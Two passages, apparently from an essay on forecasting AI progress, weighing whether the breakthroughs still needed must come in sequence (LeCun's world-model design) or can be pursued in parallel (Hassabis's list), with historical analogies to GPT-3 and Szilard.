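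LeCun's world-model design had at least three unsolved parts when he proposed it: learning a hierarchy of models from video, planning with that hierarchy, and teaching the configurator to set subgoals. Researchers can work on each part now by using handmade substitutes for the others, but they can hardly test planning properly until they have a good hierarchy. His programme therefore looks closer to the case where discoveries must come in sequence. Several items on Hassabis's list, such as long-term memory and continual learning, seem easier to pursue separately. This favours extending present systems only if the individual discoveries would take similar lengths of time, and nobody knows whether they would.

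The number of breakthroughs still needed is the least certain figure, because a list of them can turn out to be too long or too short. In 2019 a careful researcher could have listed learning from a few examples as a separate breakthrough that AI needed, but a year later GPT-3 had much of that ability without a new design. Szilard needed only one discovery, fission, to make sense of his chain reaction, but producing a bomb then took more than six years and a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.
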